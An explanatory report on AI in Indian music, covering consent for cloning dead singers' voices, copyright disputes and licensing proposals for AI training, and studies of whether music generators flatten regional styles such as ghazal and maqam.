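Indian courts reject the third premise, though it could still be right morally. Another reason to ask the family is that they knew the singer and can judge what he would have wanted. This reason treats relatives as witnesses to his wishes, whereas Rahman's account treats them as owners. Both accounts lead to the same conclusion about "Thimiri Yezhuda", where both families said yes and nobody has reported that either singer opposed such uses, but they lead to different conclusions in harder cases.

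If heirs own a dead singer's voice, they could reasonably settle a disagreement by majority, as siblings do when they sell a house. If they are witnesses to what the singer wanted, a divided family suggests that nobody knows, and it is safer not to release a song that cannot be recalled later. The drawback is that one resentful relative can stop a project that everyone else welcomes. Chinese law leans towards this second approach, since a spouse, child or parent who objects may sue alone.

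People also disagree about who belongs to the family. Rahman mentions children, partners and "soulmates". Rajput's father told the court that he was the sole heir because his son had left nobody in the first class of heirs under succession law. That class includes a widow but not an unmarried partner. A composer who consults only the legal heirs may miss the person who knew the singer best.

*The singer had refused cloning.* On Rahman's account, children could license their mother's voice even if she had vowed that nobody would clone it, just as the owner of a house may ignore a parent's wishes about it. They could not honestly do so if their role were to act as witnesses to what she wanted. The court order in Bhosle's lawsuit required written consent before anyone used her voice, which suggests that she objected to cloning she had not approved, and not necessarily to every clone.

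A.R. Rahman released "Asha Forever", a tribute to Asha Bhosle, on 8 September 2026, her birth anniversary, according to Bollywood Hungama's *A.R. Rahman unveils 'Asha Forever' tribute song for Asha Bhosle* (2026). The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi describes the tribute as AI-based, with virtual avatars of Bollywood icons, and mentions work done with Bhosle's own voice before her death. If she recorded the song herself and knew about the plan, her heirs had much less to decide.

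Singers who want to control how their voices are used after death could leave instructions in a will, but that may not be enough in India, where courts do not treat the voice as something a person can leave to anyone. A contract signed during the singer's lifetime would be safer. A singer could license a voice model to one company on stated terms, which would still bind the company after the singer's death but would not bind anyone else who trained a separate model.

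*The label owns the recordings.* In November 2026 the parents of Sidhu Moose Wala, a Punjabi star whom gunmen killed in 2022, objected when the label Saga Music released his song "Phantom". They said the label had no valid documents from them and had ignored their request to stop, according to Webindia123's *Sidhu Moose Walas parents oppose release of Phantom without legal authorisation* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Sidhu Moose Wala's parents claim music label released Phantom song without authorisation* (2026) reported that they were seeking legal action. Neither report says that AI was involved, but the dispute shows how easily a family and a label can each believe it has the final say.

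Cloning makes such disputes more likely, because a label holds hours of clean vocals and the family may hold none. Training a model on those recordings requires the label's consent even if the family agrees, but the label's consent does not show what the singer would have wanted. Mostafa would have needed to satisfy both Umm Kulthum's relatives and Gaber.

A new song in a dead singer's voice can express something she rejected. Suppose a party offers a devout singer's children a large fee for an election song that mocks her religion, and they accept because they support the party. Every premise of Rahman's argument holds, but the song plainly wrongs her. The usual defence, that playback singers perform other people's words, helps only a little because a living singer can turn down a lyric. John Paul's case is even more delicate because he appears on screen as himself.

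Blanket consent given in advance cannot deal with this problem, because nobody can assess lyrics that have not been written. Shahid Rafi says the Eros partnership rests on "the right consents" and gives the family a meaningful place, but he does not mention a veto over individual songs.

The estate of the Cuban singer Celia Cruz has partnered with the voice company ElevenLabs to let an AI version of her voice tell her life story, but the estate will not use it to make new songs, according to *Celia Cruz's voice is entering the AI era* (Gardinet, 2026). This limit protects her music better than her opinions, since a narrator who says "I" in her voice can attribute thoughts to her more directly than a song would. The estate could reduce that risk by limiting the narration to things she said or wrote.

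## Payment for songs and scripts used to train models

A company can train a music model on every song Mohammed Rafi recorded, and the model might learn how Hindi film melodies develop and which instruments usually accompany a voice, then generate a devotional song in a voice nobody recognises. Personality rights do not cover this use of his recordings, because they apply only when the public can identify someone in the result.

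Cloning a voice also takes far less music than training a music generator. RVC can clone a singer's voice from ten minutes of clean vocals, so a singer's refusal matters a great deal, but a generator trained on a million songs would sound much the same without her songs. This is why labels, unions and governments do most of the arguing about training.

Copyright covers training because a developer has to copy the works first. India's Copyright Act counts electronic storage as copying, so a developer who downloads a film song needs permission from the owners of the recording, the music and the lyrics, unless an exception applies.

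### ANI v. OpenAI

In the leading Indian case, the news agency ANI sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the Delhi High Court in 2024 for training the chatbot on its articles without permission. In February 2025 the labels T-Series and Saregama and the trade body Indian Music Industry, whose members include the three major global record companies, asked to be heard, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record companies in India want to join a lawsuit*. They feared that AI companies could take lyrics, tunes and recordings from the internet in the same way.

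Justice Amit Bansal was reluctant to widen ANI's copyright suit against OpenAI, saying "We can't keep expanding the scope of the suit," according to Storyboard18's *Delhi HC seeks OpenAI's response in ANI copyright lawsuit* (2025). The applicants offered to speak last and only on points of law, and the judge asked the parties to respond, according to afaqs' *Delhi HC asks OpenAI to respond in ANI's copyright lawsuit* (2025).

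On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to stop OpenAI from using ANI's articles while the case continues. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call this the first Indian decision on whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. The judge provisionally held that the training was covered by section 52(1)(a) of the Copyright Act, which permits fair dealing for "private or personal use, including research". According to Srivastava, in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news*, he reasoned that OpenAI uses the collected text privately, that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, and that ANI had not shown that the model memorised and repeated them.

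He also weighed the consequences of an injunction, writing that it would hurt the models being developed in India and that developing a language model would be "economically unviable" if it required licences from many sources. However, as Thyagarajan points out in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, his ruling rests on the facts of ANI's case and does not establish that developers never need a licence.

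Section 52(1)(a) applies to any work except a computer program, so the developer of a music generator could rely on it too. But a label would have stronger arguments than ANI had. A generator's songs compete on the same streaming services as the songs it learned from, which a judge could find unfair, while a news article reports facts that anyone may repeat. Labels and lyricists may also be able to prove memorisation, because lyrics are short and appear on many websites. In November 2025, in a case brought by the German music rights society GEMA, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised lyrics.

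Both sides have appealed. ANI argues that Indian law allows only "fair dealing" for listed purposes, not the broader American "fair use", and that commercial use on this scale is neither private use nor research, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). OpenAI is challenging the judge's finding that Indian law applied because the company had accessed the articles from India. It says that access alone is not infringement and that all the training took place abroad, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks Indian court to rule copyright law cannot cover overseas AI* (2026). ANI replies that the training began with taking articles from its website in India. The court listed the appeals for 5 December 2026.

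Location may matter even more to labels. If OpenAI wins on this point, an Indian label or screenwriter would probably have to sue a foreign developer abroad over training. ANI's reply may not help labels, because they distribute songs through global platforms, and a developer could have copied a Tamil song from a server outside India.

### The proposed compulsory licence

While the case was under way, an eight-member government committee worked on a different solution. In a working paper of 8 December 2025, subtitled "One Nation, One Licence, One Payment", a majority recommended letting developers train on any work they had lawfully accessed, in return for royalties. Under the main terms, as set out in Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025), copyright owners would not be able to refuse.

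The lawful access requirement would bar developers from getting around paywalls or copy protection. It could matter a great deal for music, because streaming services protect their audio against copying. It would also exclude leaked scripts, and most film scripts are never published.

A developer would owe nothing until it earned money from its model, and would then pay a fixed percentage of its global gross revenue, according to IP Helpdesk's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025), a European Commission summary. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and courts could review it. Companies already earning money from models trained on protected works would have to pay too.

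A new non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the money. Its members would be copyright societies, one for each class of works, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*. Developers would have to disclose summaries of the categories, sources and nature of their training data, which the collective would use to divide the money between classes such as music and text.

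The committee rejected three main alternatives. Most technology companies wanted a blanket exception for text and data mining, the automated copying of works for analysis. The committee thought this would leave creators "powerless to seek compensation". It also rejected an exception with an opt-out, under which owners would have to object to the use of their works, because small creators often don't know about scraping, can't detect it and have little bargaining power. It decided voluntary licensing could not work because there are too many copyright owners for developers to negotiate with.

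The argument against voluntary licensing is weaker for film music than for the web as a whole, since a few labels hold the recordings of much of Hindi film music. But a label's licence may not cover the tune, as the dispute between Ilaiyaraaja and Saregama shows, so even a few contracts might not be enough. Under a blanket licence, a developer would not need to know who owned a tune, though the composer and the label would still have to settle who got the royalty.

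According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, a SpicyIP blog critique of the proposal, the committee has gone out of its way to reward an intermediary instead of an author. Takshashila (2026), an Indian policy think tank, argues that the licence would slow innovation and fail the creators it is meant to protect. It prefers a copyright exception for publicly accessible material, with an opt-out, and commercial deals for private collections.

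The proposal has no legal force unless Parliament amends the Copyright Act. The committee left authorship, moral rights and liability for what models generate to a second paper, which it promised within two months. That paper was still not ready in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).

If the judges hearing the appeals uphold the July ruling, developers will already have for free what the committee wants them to pay for, and they will fight the proposed royalty harder. If ANI wins, they will find a licence that protects them from lawsuits much more attractive. Justice Bansal's worry about the cost of many separate licences does not apply to a single licence, though a high royalty rate could still hurt Indian developers.

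### How the split decides who gains

How the money is divided could matter as much to a small label as the royalty rate. At a rate of 2%, a developer earning ₹5,000 crore a year worldwide would owe ₹100 crore. If music made up a tenth of its training data and the collective divided the money in proportion, music owners would share ₹10 crore.

Suppose that two labels own all the music. A Hindi label has 90,000 songs of five minutes each, or 7,500 hours. A label in a small language has 10,000 folk recordings of fifteen minutes each, or 2,500 hours. Listeners play the Hindi songs 990 crore times a year and the folk recordings 10 crore times. These figures are invented.

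| Basis for the split | Hindi label | Small-language label | Small label's income per recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of recordings | ₹9 crore | ₹1 crore | ₹1,000 |
| Hours of music | ₹7.5 crore | ₹2.5 crore | ₹2,500 |
| Plays by listeners | ₹9.9 crore | ₹10 lakh | ₹100 |

If payments were split by hours instead of plays, the small label would earn 25 times as much, while the Hindi label would lose only about a quarter of its income. The small label therefore has far more at stake, but if one copyright society represents all music, the large Hindi labels will probably have the most influence over its rules.

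Hours best reflect how much audio the developer used, though they favour long recordings over short ones. Plays measure what people like to hear, which is a poor guide to what a model learned. The collective could instead count how often users ask the model for music in each language. If 5% of requests were for the small language, its label would receive ₹50 lakh. The collective would need the developer's records to count these requests.

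None of these methods pays more for scarce music. Because datasets contain so little regional music, another hour of folk song probably improves a model more than another hour of Hindi film music. A small label could charge for that extra value in a voluntary deal, but not under a compulsory licence, because the developer could use the recordings without its agreement.

Registration could also shift money away from small labels. Owners would have to register their works to receive royalties, according to Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025). Suppose the Hindi label registers everything and the small label, which has one part-time clerk, registers only 2,000 recordings. If the collective divides the whole pool equally among registered recordings, the small label's share falls from ₹1 crore to about ₹22 lakh, and the Hindi label collects the other ₹78 lakh.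 A fair scheme would hold the ₹78 lakh until the small label could claim it.

Each label would then have to share its income with the people who made the songs. Composers and lyricists have a good claim under section 19(9). Singers have a weaker one, because the proposal would pay only copyright owners. A playback singer might receive nothing when her recordings are used to train a model to sing, unless the final rules also paid performers.

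### What labels, writers and developers want

Saregama wants to license its catalogue for AI and stop unlicensed use. Its managing director, Vikram Mehra, told analysts that the company supports AI versions of its songs when they are licensed, credited and paid for, according to Rediff's *Saregama's AI Vision* (2026). It is investing in technology to find unauthorised AI covers and remakes on streaming platforms, and is approaching their makers about owning and distributing such versions itself. Two of its teams also use AI to make content and reduce staff costs. Saregama therefore shares an interest with its singers and composers in fighting unlicensed use, but not in using AI to save on labour.

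A compulsory licence would take away Saregama's strongest bargaining tool, the right to refuse. At the committee's consultation, the content industry asked for voluntary licensing, under which the owner of a famous catalogue could charge a high price. A small label that developers would never approach gives up much less under a compulsory scheme and might receive its first payment.

The Screenwriters Association has asked for both consent and payment, but the committee's licence would provide only payment. Consent matters to writers because a model trained on their scripts could take over some of their future work, and royalties may not make up for that. Section 19(9) also covers scripts, but most screenwriters are still paid only once, so a right to share in training royalties might be hard to enforce.

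Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association, dissented from the committee's proposal for a compulsory licence, which the IT ministry supported. Nasscom wants a copyright exception for commercial and non-commercial training on lawfully accessed works. Owners could opt out with a machine-readable notice on public websites, or by contract for other material. *Response to Working Paper* (2026) is by CCIA, a US-based trade body whose members include AI developers that rely on copyright rules favouring innovation and public access.

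An opt-out would suit a news website better than a record label. A newspaper can put a notice on its own pages, but a label cannot put one on every copy of a song that fans have uploaded elsewhere. Owners would also need to know what went into a model to check whether developers had respected an opt-out, so the proposed disclosures would be useful under either system. However, a label could not tell from a summary of categories whether a developer had used a particular song.

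The rules on training also affect film-makers who use AI tools. The entertainment lawyer Priyanka Khimani told The Hollywood Reporter India about a project whose creators realised only after finishing it that it might infringe copyright, because nobody had checked whether the underlying material was licensed. A compulsory licence would reduce the risk that a tool was trained unlawfully, but it would not protect a film-maker whose generated song closely resembles an existing one. The overdue second paper is meant to cover that issue.

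### Japan and Singapore

Japan lets developers train models on copyrighted works without permission or payment in most cases. A 2018 amendment to its Copyright Act, Article 30-4, allows people to use a work for purposes such as data analysis if they do not aim to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses, or to let others enjoy them. Commercial companies can rely on this exception, and copyright owners have no general right to opt out. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

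In 2024, guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs narrowed the apparent scope of the exception. A developer who trains a general music model on thousands of anime songs would normally qualify, but one who trains a model on a single composer's songs to reproduce recognisable passages would not, because the aim is for listeners to enjoy the composer's own expression. Copyright does not, however, protect the composer's style.

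Singapore's Copyright Act 2021 allows copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies. The developer must have lawful access to the work, as in the Indian proposal, but owes no royalty. Contracts cannot override the exception, so a label that sold access to its catalogue could not forbid training in the terms of sale.

The Indian proposal, like Singapore's exception, would not let owners keep lawfully accessed works out of training, but it would require that they be paid. The small-language label in the example would receive nothing under Singapore's exception. Under the Indian proposal, it would receive between ₹10 lakh and ₹2.5 crore a year, depending on the split, if it registered all its recordings.

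A royalty only on training done in India would encourage developers to train in Singapore or Japan instead. The committee's choice to base the royalty on global revenue would avoid this if the royalty applied to any company selling its model in India, wherever it trained the model. Foreign companies would then have to pay or leave India, which is one of OpenAI's largest markets by number of users. But many of those users pay nothing, so a high royalty on worldwide revenue could cost a company more than it earns in India.

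## Whether music models push regional music toward Western styles

Many musicians and researchers fear that generators trained mostly on Western recordings will make regional music sound more like Western pop. Stylistic flattening occurs when works in a regional style take on the features of globally dominant styles. For example, a generator flattens a ghazal, a sung Urdu poem in couplets, if it keeps the words and the sitar but gives them the beat, chords and tuning of a pop song.

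Poor quality and lack of variety can both be mistaken for a shift toward a dominant style. A badly generated ghazal is evidence of that shift only if it has also moved closer to the dominant style. A model's songs could all resemble each other and still be faithful ghazals.

The fear that music models push regional music toward Western styles combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that training data contain little regional music, which researchers can test by counting hours. The second is that models asked for a regional style produce something else, usually nearer the mainstream, which researchers can test by comparing generated songs with real ones. The third is that the music people release is losing its regional features, which only a comparison of releases over several years could show. The first claim could be true without the second if models learn well from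 few examples, and the second could be true without the third if musicians discard the bad results.

### What a regional song can lose

A piano divides the octave into twelve equal steps called semitones, each 100 cents wide. Many traditions use notes that fall between the piano's keys. In Rast, one of the main modes (maqams) of Arabic music, the third note is about 350 cents above the home note, halfway between the piano's minor third at 300 and its major third at 400. A model that can only produce piano notes will play one of those two instead, about 50 cents off. The listener then hears something like an ordinary minor or major scale, without the note that gives the maqam much of its character.

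How much rounding distorts the pitch depends on the tradition. Turkish theory puts the same note higher, at about 385 cents, so rounding it to 400 shifts it by only 15 cents.

In Hindustani music, the classical music of northern India, how a performer moves between notes matters as much as the notes themselves. A raga is a melodic framework that sets which notes a performer may use and how the melody may move among them. Singers join notes with a *meend*, a glide from one to the next, or decorate them with a *murki*, a quick turn. Such ornaments are generally called *gamaka*. The ragas Bhupali and Deshkar use the same five notes but differ in which ones the performer dwells on and how she approaches them. A music model could therefore use the correct notes for Bhupali and still produce Deshkar.

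Rhythm can suffer too. A tala is a cycle of beats that repeats throughout a piece. Teental has sixteen beats and fits comfortably over a four-beat pop drum pattern, but rupak has seven, grouped as three, two and two, and does not.

Indian music adopted the harmonium, a small keyboard organ from Europe, although it has fixed notes and cannot glide between them. All India Radio kept it off the air for about thirty years from 1940, but singers went on using it because they could sing the glides over its fixed notes. A song generator produces the voice as well as the accompaniment, so no singer can put the glides back. Voice conversion poses less of a threat to these glides because it keeps the guide singer's ornaments.

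### How much regional music the datasets contain

*Missing Melodies* (Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury, 2024) examined 152 papers that introduced music datasets, which together contain more than a million hours of music. It found that 14.6% of the music came from the Global South, which includes South and Central Asia, the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and Oceania in its classification. It counts East Asia as part of the North.

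The regional totals behind that percentage add up to only about 11,500 hours, roughly 1% of the approximately 1.1 million hours in the genre totals, and give a Southern share of 14.1%. South Asia has more than a quarter of the world's people but accounts for 589 of these hours, or about 5%. Another 570 hours are Middle Eastern and 28 are African.

Researchers also published these datasets, whereas Suno and Udio keep their training data secret. Over half of the hours with a known region are European and only 8% are American, which Mehta and colleagues attribute to the many copyright-free European classical recordings. A company building a pop generator probably used a very different mix. It may have included even less Indian music, or much more, since Hindi film songs are easy to find online.

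*Missing Melodies* assumes that a model's performance in a style is proportional to the hours of that style in its training data. More data generally helps, but the relationship may be weaker than that. *UniVerse* (2026) trained models to answer questions about music from many traditions and found no significant correlation between the amount of training material and the results across 25 languages. This weakens the assumption but doesn't refute it, because the models were tested on understanding music, not generating it.

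Some regional detail disappears before training starts. About half of the papers in the survey worked on symbolic music, meaning notation instead of sound. The common MIDI format gives each note a number on the piano's twelve-step scale and treats any pitch in between as a bend. *Who Gets Heard?* (2025) adds that datasets often file whole traditions under "world" or "ethnic", while Western dance music gets labels as narrow as "melodic house". A model cannot learn the difference between a Baul song from Bengal and a qawwali if both have the same label. This argument is based on how the datasets are designed, and nobody seems to have measured how much the labels affect the music that models generate.

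### How GlobalDISCO tested the generators

*Bias Beyond Borders* (Solak, Grötschla et al., 2025) presents the broadest test of how music models render regional styles, using GlobalDISCO, a dataset of 73,792 generated and 92,859 real tracks. The team gathered the genres and biographies of about 9,300 artists from 79 countries, capping the number from any one country. A language model turned each profile into a short description of the artist's style and wrote new lyrics. One Turkish band's description listed Turkish folk, Sufi and arabesque music, Anatolian rock and pop/rock, with male voices and satirical lyrics. The team gave the descriptions and lyrics to four commercial generators, Suno, Udio, Mureka and Riffusion, and compared the results with the artists' real recordings.

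One of their measures was Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). An audio model first turns each track into a list of numbers that describes its sound. FAD then treats each collection of tracks as a bell-shaped cloud. The cloud has a centre *μ*, which is the average list, and a spread *Σ*, a table of how much the numbers vary and vary together. The distance between two collections is

FAD = |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|² + tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

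where tr means the sum of the entries on the table's diagonal. The first part grows as the centres move apart, and the second as the spreads come to differ. If the audio model gave each track a single number, the formula would shrink to

FAD = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² + (*σ*₁ − *σ*₂)²

where *σ* is the standard deviation, the typical distance of a track from the average.

Suno's ghazals were closer to real pop songs than to real ghazals. An example with invented numbers shows how such a distance is calculated. Suppose each song gets a score for how regular its beat is. Real ghazals average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, real pop songs average 20 with a standard deviation of 3, and a model's ghazals average 17 with a standard deviation of 3. The distance from the generated ghazals to real ghazals is then (10 − 17)² + (4 − 3)² = 50, while the distance to real pop is only (20 − 17)² + (3 − 3)² = 9.

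A single FAD score is not enough to tell what is wrong with the generated music. If the generated ghazals had the correct average of 10 but were nearly identical to each other, with a standard deviation of 1, they would still be 9 away from the real ones. FAD also tends to come out too high on small collections, and some countries had as few as 75 generated tracks. The team therefore repeated the comparison with Kernel Audio Distance (KAD), which does not assume bell-shaped clouds, and found much the same pattern. The table shows KAD scores for some of the 13 regions, using one of the team's three audio models. Lower scores mean that the generated music was closer to real recordings from the region.

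| Region | Mureka | Suno | Udio | Riffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern America | 8.9 | 6.6 | 5.8 | 3.3 |
| Western Europe | 11.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Latin America | 10.8 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Eastern Asia | 14.5 | 11.3 | 7.9 | 9.2 |
| Southern Asia | 15.7 | 14.9 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
| Northern Africa | 14.7 | 12.0 | 9.1 | 6.8 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 15.5 | 12.4 | 9.6 | 9.8 |

All four generators did worse on southern Asia than on northern America, but the gap varied widely. Lower scores are better, and on each of the three audio models used for scoring, Udio's score for southern Asia was less than half of Suno's. A user in Mumbai could therefore have got better results by switching from Suno to Udio. Udio's own regional gap depends on the audio model. Its score for southern Asia was about a quarter higher than for northern America on the model in the table, and about two and a half times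 as high on another.

A scarcity of recorded music does not easily explain the results for Eastern Asia. Japan, South Korea and China have huge recording industries, yet all four generators did worse there than in Latin America. Mureka, made by the Chinese company Kunlun Tech, got one of its worst scores for Eastern Asia.

These regional scores measure how far generated songs are from real Indian music, but a song can be far from it without being close to any other style. For the six regional genres with the worst scores, the team therefore also measured how far the generated songs were from real pop and rock. Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock than to real recordings of the genre in five of the six genres. Suno's songs were closer to pop and rock in two, ghazal and opera.

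This is the best evidence of flattening so far, but it comes from the worst cases, so it does not suggest that five in six genres would generally fare as badly. The team also published examples in which human listeners confirmed the pull toward the mainstream, but it chose them because they showed the effect, so they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The generators date from spring 2025, and at least Suno has since released newer versions.

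### The mainstream is not the same as the West

K-pop scored nearly as well as the leading mainstream genres, although it is Korean. Australian pub rock, opera and classical music scored badly, although they are Western, and so did soukous, a Central African dance music. In these results, popular modern styles therefore scored better than niche or older ones, wherever they came from. Solak and colleagues point out that K-pop and southern hip hop have worldwide audiences and a great deal of easily accessible audio online.

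The real pop and rock recordings used for comparison appear to come from the same 79-country collection, so a ghazal that moved closer to pop may have moved toward Turkish or Indian pop as well as American pop.

Hindi film songs have an enormous online audience and have mixed ragas with Western harmony for generations, so music generators may handle them much as they handle K-pop. The Indian styles at risk would then be those such as ghazal and Marathi folk song, and they might drift toward Bollywood's style. A Marathi singer would have the same complaint either way, but a policy that guarded only against American influence would not address drift toward Bollywood.

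K-pop may also have scored well because it was already close to Western styles. Korean producers built the genre largely from American pop, hip hop and dance music, so a model that pushes music toward Western styles would change it little.

### Whether the measures can detect a raga

FAD and KAD can only detect differences that their underlying audio model captures. *Missing Melodies* examined the training clips of PANNs, one of the three audio models used in GlobalDISCO. About two-thirds of the clips contained a guitar, piano or drums, while fewer than 3% contained a sitar, tabla, accordion or bagpipes.

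An audio model with that background might give almost the same scores to a correct raga and a wrong one, which would make the generators look better than they are. The scores could also make them look worse, because generated songs have a clean studio sound while many real folk recordings are noisy or live, and the measure may respond more to hiss than to tuning. The three audio models mostly agreed with each other, which makes random error less of a concern, but they may all share the same gap in training.

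Better audio models should reduce the problem. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) evaluated such models on music from around the world and found that larger ones typically did better on non-Western music, although results still declined for culturally distant traditions.

Software that rates how good music sounds can also influence what generators learn, because developers use its scores to select training data and to reward models for good output. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such software in *Genre Bias or Aesthetic Perception?* and found that it systematically overrated pop and underrated good work in other genres. A generator trained using biased scores could drift toward pop even if its training data included plenty of ghazals, though the researchers also found a way to reduce the bias.

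### Teaching a model Hindustani and Turkish music

If models render regional music poorly because they have had too little of it to learn from, extra training on it should help. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025) tested this on two open generators, MusicGen and Mustango, in *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*. The group's earlier trial on small datasets had given mixed results. This time they used about 209 hours of Hindustani and 157 hours of Turkish makam recordings, cut into 30-second clips. Each clip's description named the raga or makam, rhythmic cycle and instruments.

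The researchers left the original models unchanged and trained adapters, small extra networks inserted between the existing layers. Adapters in the middle layers of MusicGen produced loud beeps and static, probably because those layers hold basic musical knowledge such as timbre and rhythm. Adapters in the last layers added regional detail without damaging the rest of the music. Adapters with about 40 million parameters worked best overall, while much larger ones tended to overfit. The best MusicGen adapter for Hindustani music took 20 hours of graphics processor time, which a university or a small label could afford.

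Listeners preferred MusicGen, although Mustango had better automatic scores. On Hindustani music, Mustango came closer to real recordings, with a Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) of 6.4 against 10.0 for MusicGen. Listeners praised Mustango's rich instrumental textures and its rendering of vocal ornaments, but heard misaligned notes and wrong pitches. MusicGen was clearer and more coherent, but had a narrower range of instruments, rhythms and melodies. On Turkish music, Mustango again had the lower FAD and listeners again preferred MusicGen.

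The listeners chose the version that sounded more polished over the one with the better ornaments. If that is common, commercial pressure could favour flattening regional styles even when software can preserve them. But the evidence is thin, because only two listeners, one of them a music expert, judged ten prompts per comparison. They rated overall quality and did not check whether a piece followed its raga. They also compared the adapted models only with each other, so the results do not show how much the extra training improved on the originals.

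Training a model on one musical tradition may also improve its performance on related ones. *CultureMERT* (2025) adapted an audio model to Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, and found that it also did well on Hindustani, Turkish and Greek folk music. The model recognises music but does not generate it. If generators behave the same way, training on Carnatic recordings could improve a model's Turkish music, and small traditions would not each need a large collection of their own.

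### Tests of newer models in 2026

Language models can compose by writing notation, so researchers can check whether the music follows the theory that the models can answer questions about. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (Kader, Sazzad and colleagues, 2026) first tested 33 language models with multiple-choice questions on Hindustani and Bengali music. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.8% of the theory questions correctly. Most of the open models scored between 23% and 40%, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

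The researchers then asked the best nine models to set lyrics to melodies in the style of the Bengali songwriters Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam. Three trained listeners judged twenty songs from each model. They placed 19 of Gemini's 20 in the broad genre of South Asian classical music, but recognised the requested songwriter's style in only 8. An automatic check of whether songs kept to the permitted scale was useless for judging style, since some models did so almost perfectly but the listeners recognised the requested style in none of their songs.

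This looks like flattening within South Asia, with two distinct repertoires blurred into generic "Indian classical" music. But the notation may be partly responsible. It cannot represent a *meend* (a glide between notes) or a note between the keys, and performers learn many of these details by ear. The listeners heard no real songs by Tagore or Nazrul played back from the same bare notation, so it is unclear how many they would have recognised. If they had recognised only 12 in 20, Gemini's 8 would be a fairly good result. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, and newer language models may do better.

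*MazzikaAI* (August 2026) tests quarter-tones directly. The system turns an Arabic musician's playing into written instructions for a general text-to-music model, which then generates the accompaniment. One instruction, for example, is to slide from D up to a half-flat E, the third in Rast on C. With these instructions, the model kept to the right home note and played a significantly larger share of its melody between the piano's pitches. It mostly played the half-flat E in roughly the right area but did not hold it as a stable note, so the worked example of a model choosing between 300 and 400 cents is too simple for this case. A singer who rests on the half-flat E would still find the accompaniment out of tune.

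Text instructions don't require retraining the model, and a maqam expert with no programming experience can correct them. But the model can follow them only as far as its training allows.

It is unclear whether the weakness lies in the sounds a model has learned or in the words people use to ask for them. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), listeners in three countries heard music that MusicGen had made from English descriptions of tastes. The study attributed the model's bias to its English-trained text component and found no comparable bias in the sounds it could generate. However, four prompts about taste are a poor test of maqam tuning, and the *MazzikaAI* results suggest the opposite for a different model. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving a model a hummed melody, which MusicGen accepts, instead of a description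 and measuring whether its tuning improves.

The wording of prompts still matters because users rely on genre names. *From Prompting to Describing* (Park and Arthur, 2026) compared 200 real English prompts for Udio with listeners' descriptions of the resulting music. About 95% of the prompts named a genre, and genre words made up 39% of the prompt text, compared with 15% of the listeners' descriptions. Genre names will give users little help with a style that is labeled "world" in the training data.

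The choice of model may influence the music more than even a detailed prompt does. *MADlibs* (Keating, Schaffer and colleagues, 2026) tested three open generators, MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, on 10,000 prompts written by each of five methods. Changing the prompt-writing method altered the music's measurable features about a quarter to a third as much as changing the generator did. All three generators produced less varied music than a collection of about 700 human-made tracks. On the scale used, the human tracks differed from each other by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.52 for DiffRhythm, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.33 for ACE-Step. ACE-Step, the newest of the three, followed its prompts most closely but produced the least varied music.

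The generators overused C and G major as well as piano, drums and bass guitar, although their tempos varied as much as those of human music. These keys and instruments are common in mainstream Western pop, but the experiment covered only instrumental music and included no specific requests for regional styles. It measured how similar the generated pieces were, and each generator's pieces were similar in different ways. Musicians who all use one service would therefore sound more alike than musicians who use several.

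### Whether released music is converging

No published study appears to show that AI has made regional music on sale or on streaming services more Western or more like mainstream pop.

*Dream machine* (2026) cites an announcement by the French streaming service Deezer that AI-generated tracks made up 44% of its new uploads in April 2026, or 75,000 a day. It also cites a report that 56.9% of new independent songs in China are AI-generated. These counts don't measure style, and an upload that nobody plays can do little to change a tradition. The Chinese figure is more important because it suggests that most new independent songs in at least one large non-Western market already depend on how well generators handle local music.

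Producers who tried text-to-music tools for *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) found them weak on subgenres and less common styles and worried that they would make music more uniform. One said that musicians should use AI for inspiration and to generate sounds, not to make their music for them. Poor rendering of less common styles could plausibly lead to convergence, but only if musicians accept the generator's version. A composer who hears a sitar line without glides can hire a sitar player to redo it, but a shop owner who needs devotional background music by the evening probably won't.

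Generated songs could also reinforce the Western bias in later models, because the songs end up online, where developers collect training data. *Missing Melodies* gives a small example from research, the MusicBench dataset, which grew from about 5,000 to 37,000 clips through altered copies of existing music. The dataset kept its original imbalance, and only 2.6% of it is Asian. The cycle breaks if developers filter out synthetic tracks or regional labels supply new recordings.

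Future studies will have to separate the effect of AI from changes that were already under way. Film composers put ragas over Western chords long before song generators existed, and pitch-correction software was already pulling sung notes toward the fixed pitches of the piano. Some of the shift toward Western styles is also deliberate. Collective Artists Network made its invented band Trilok a rock group that plays devotional songs, and a human band could have made the same choice.

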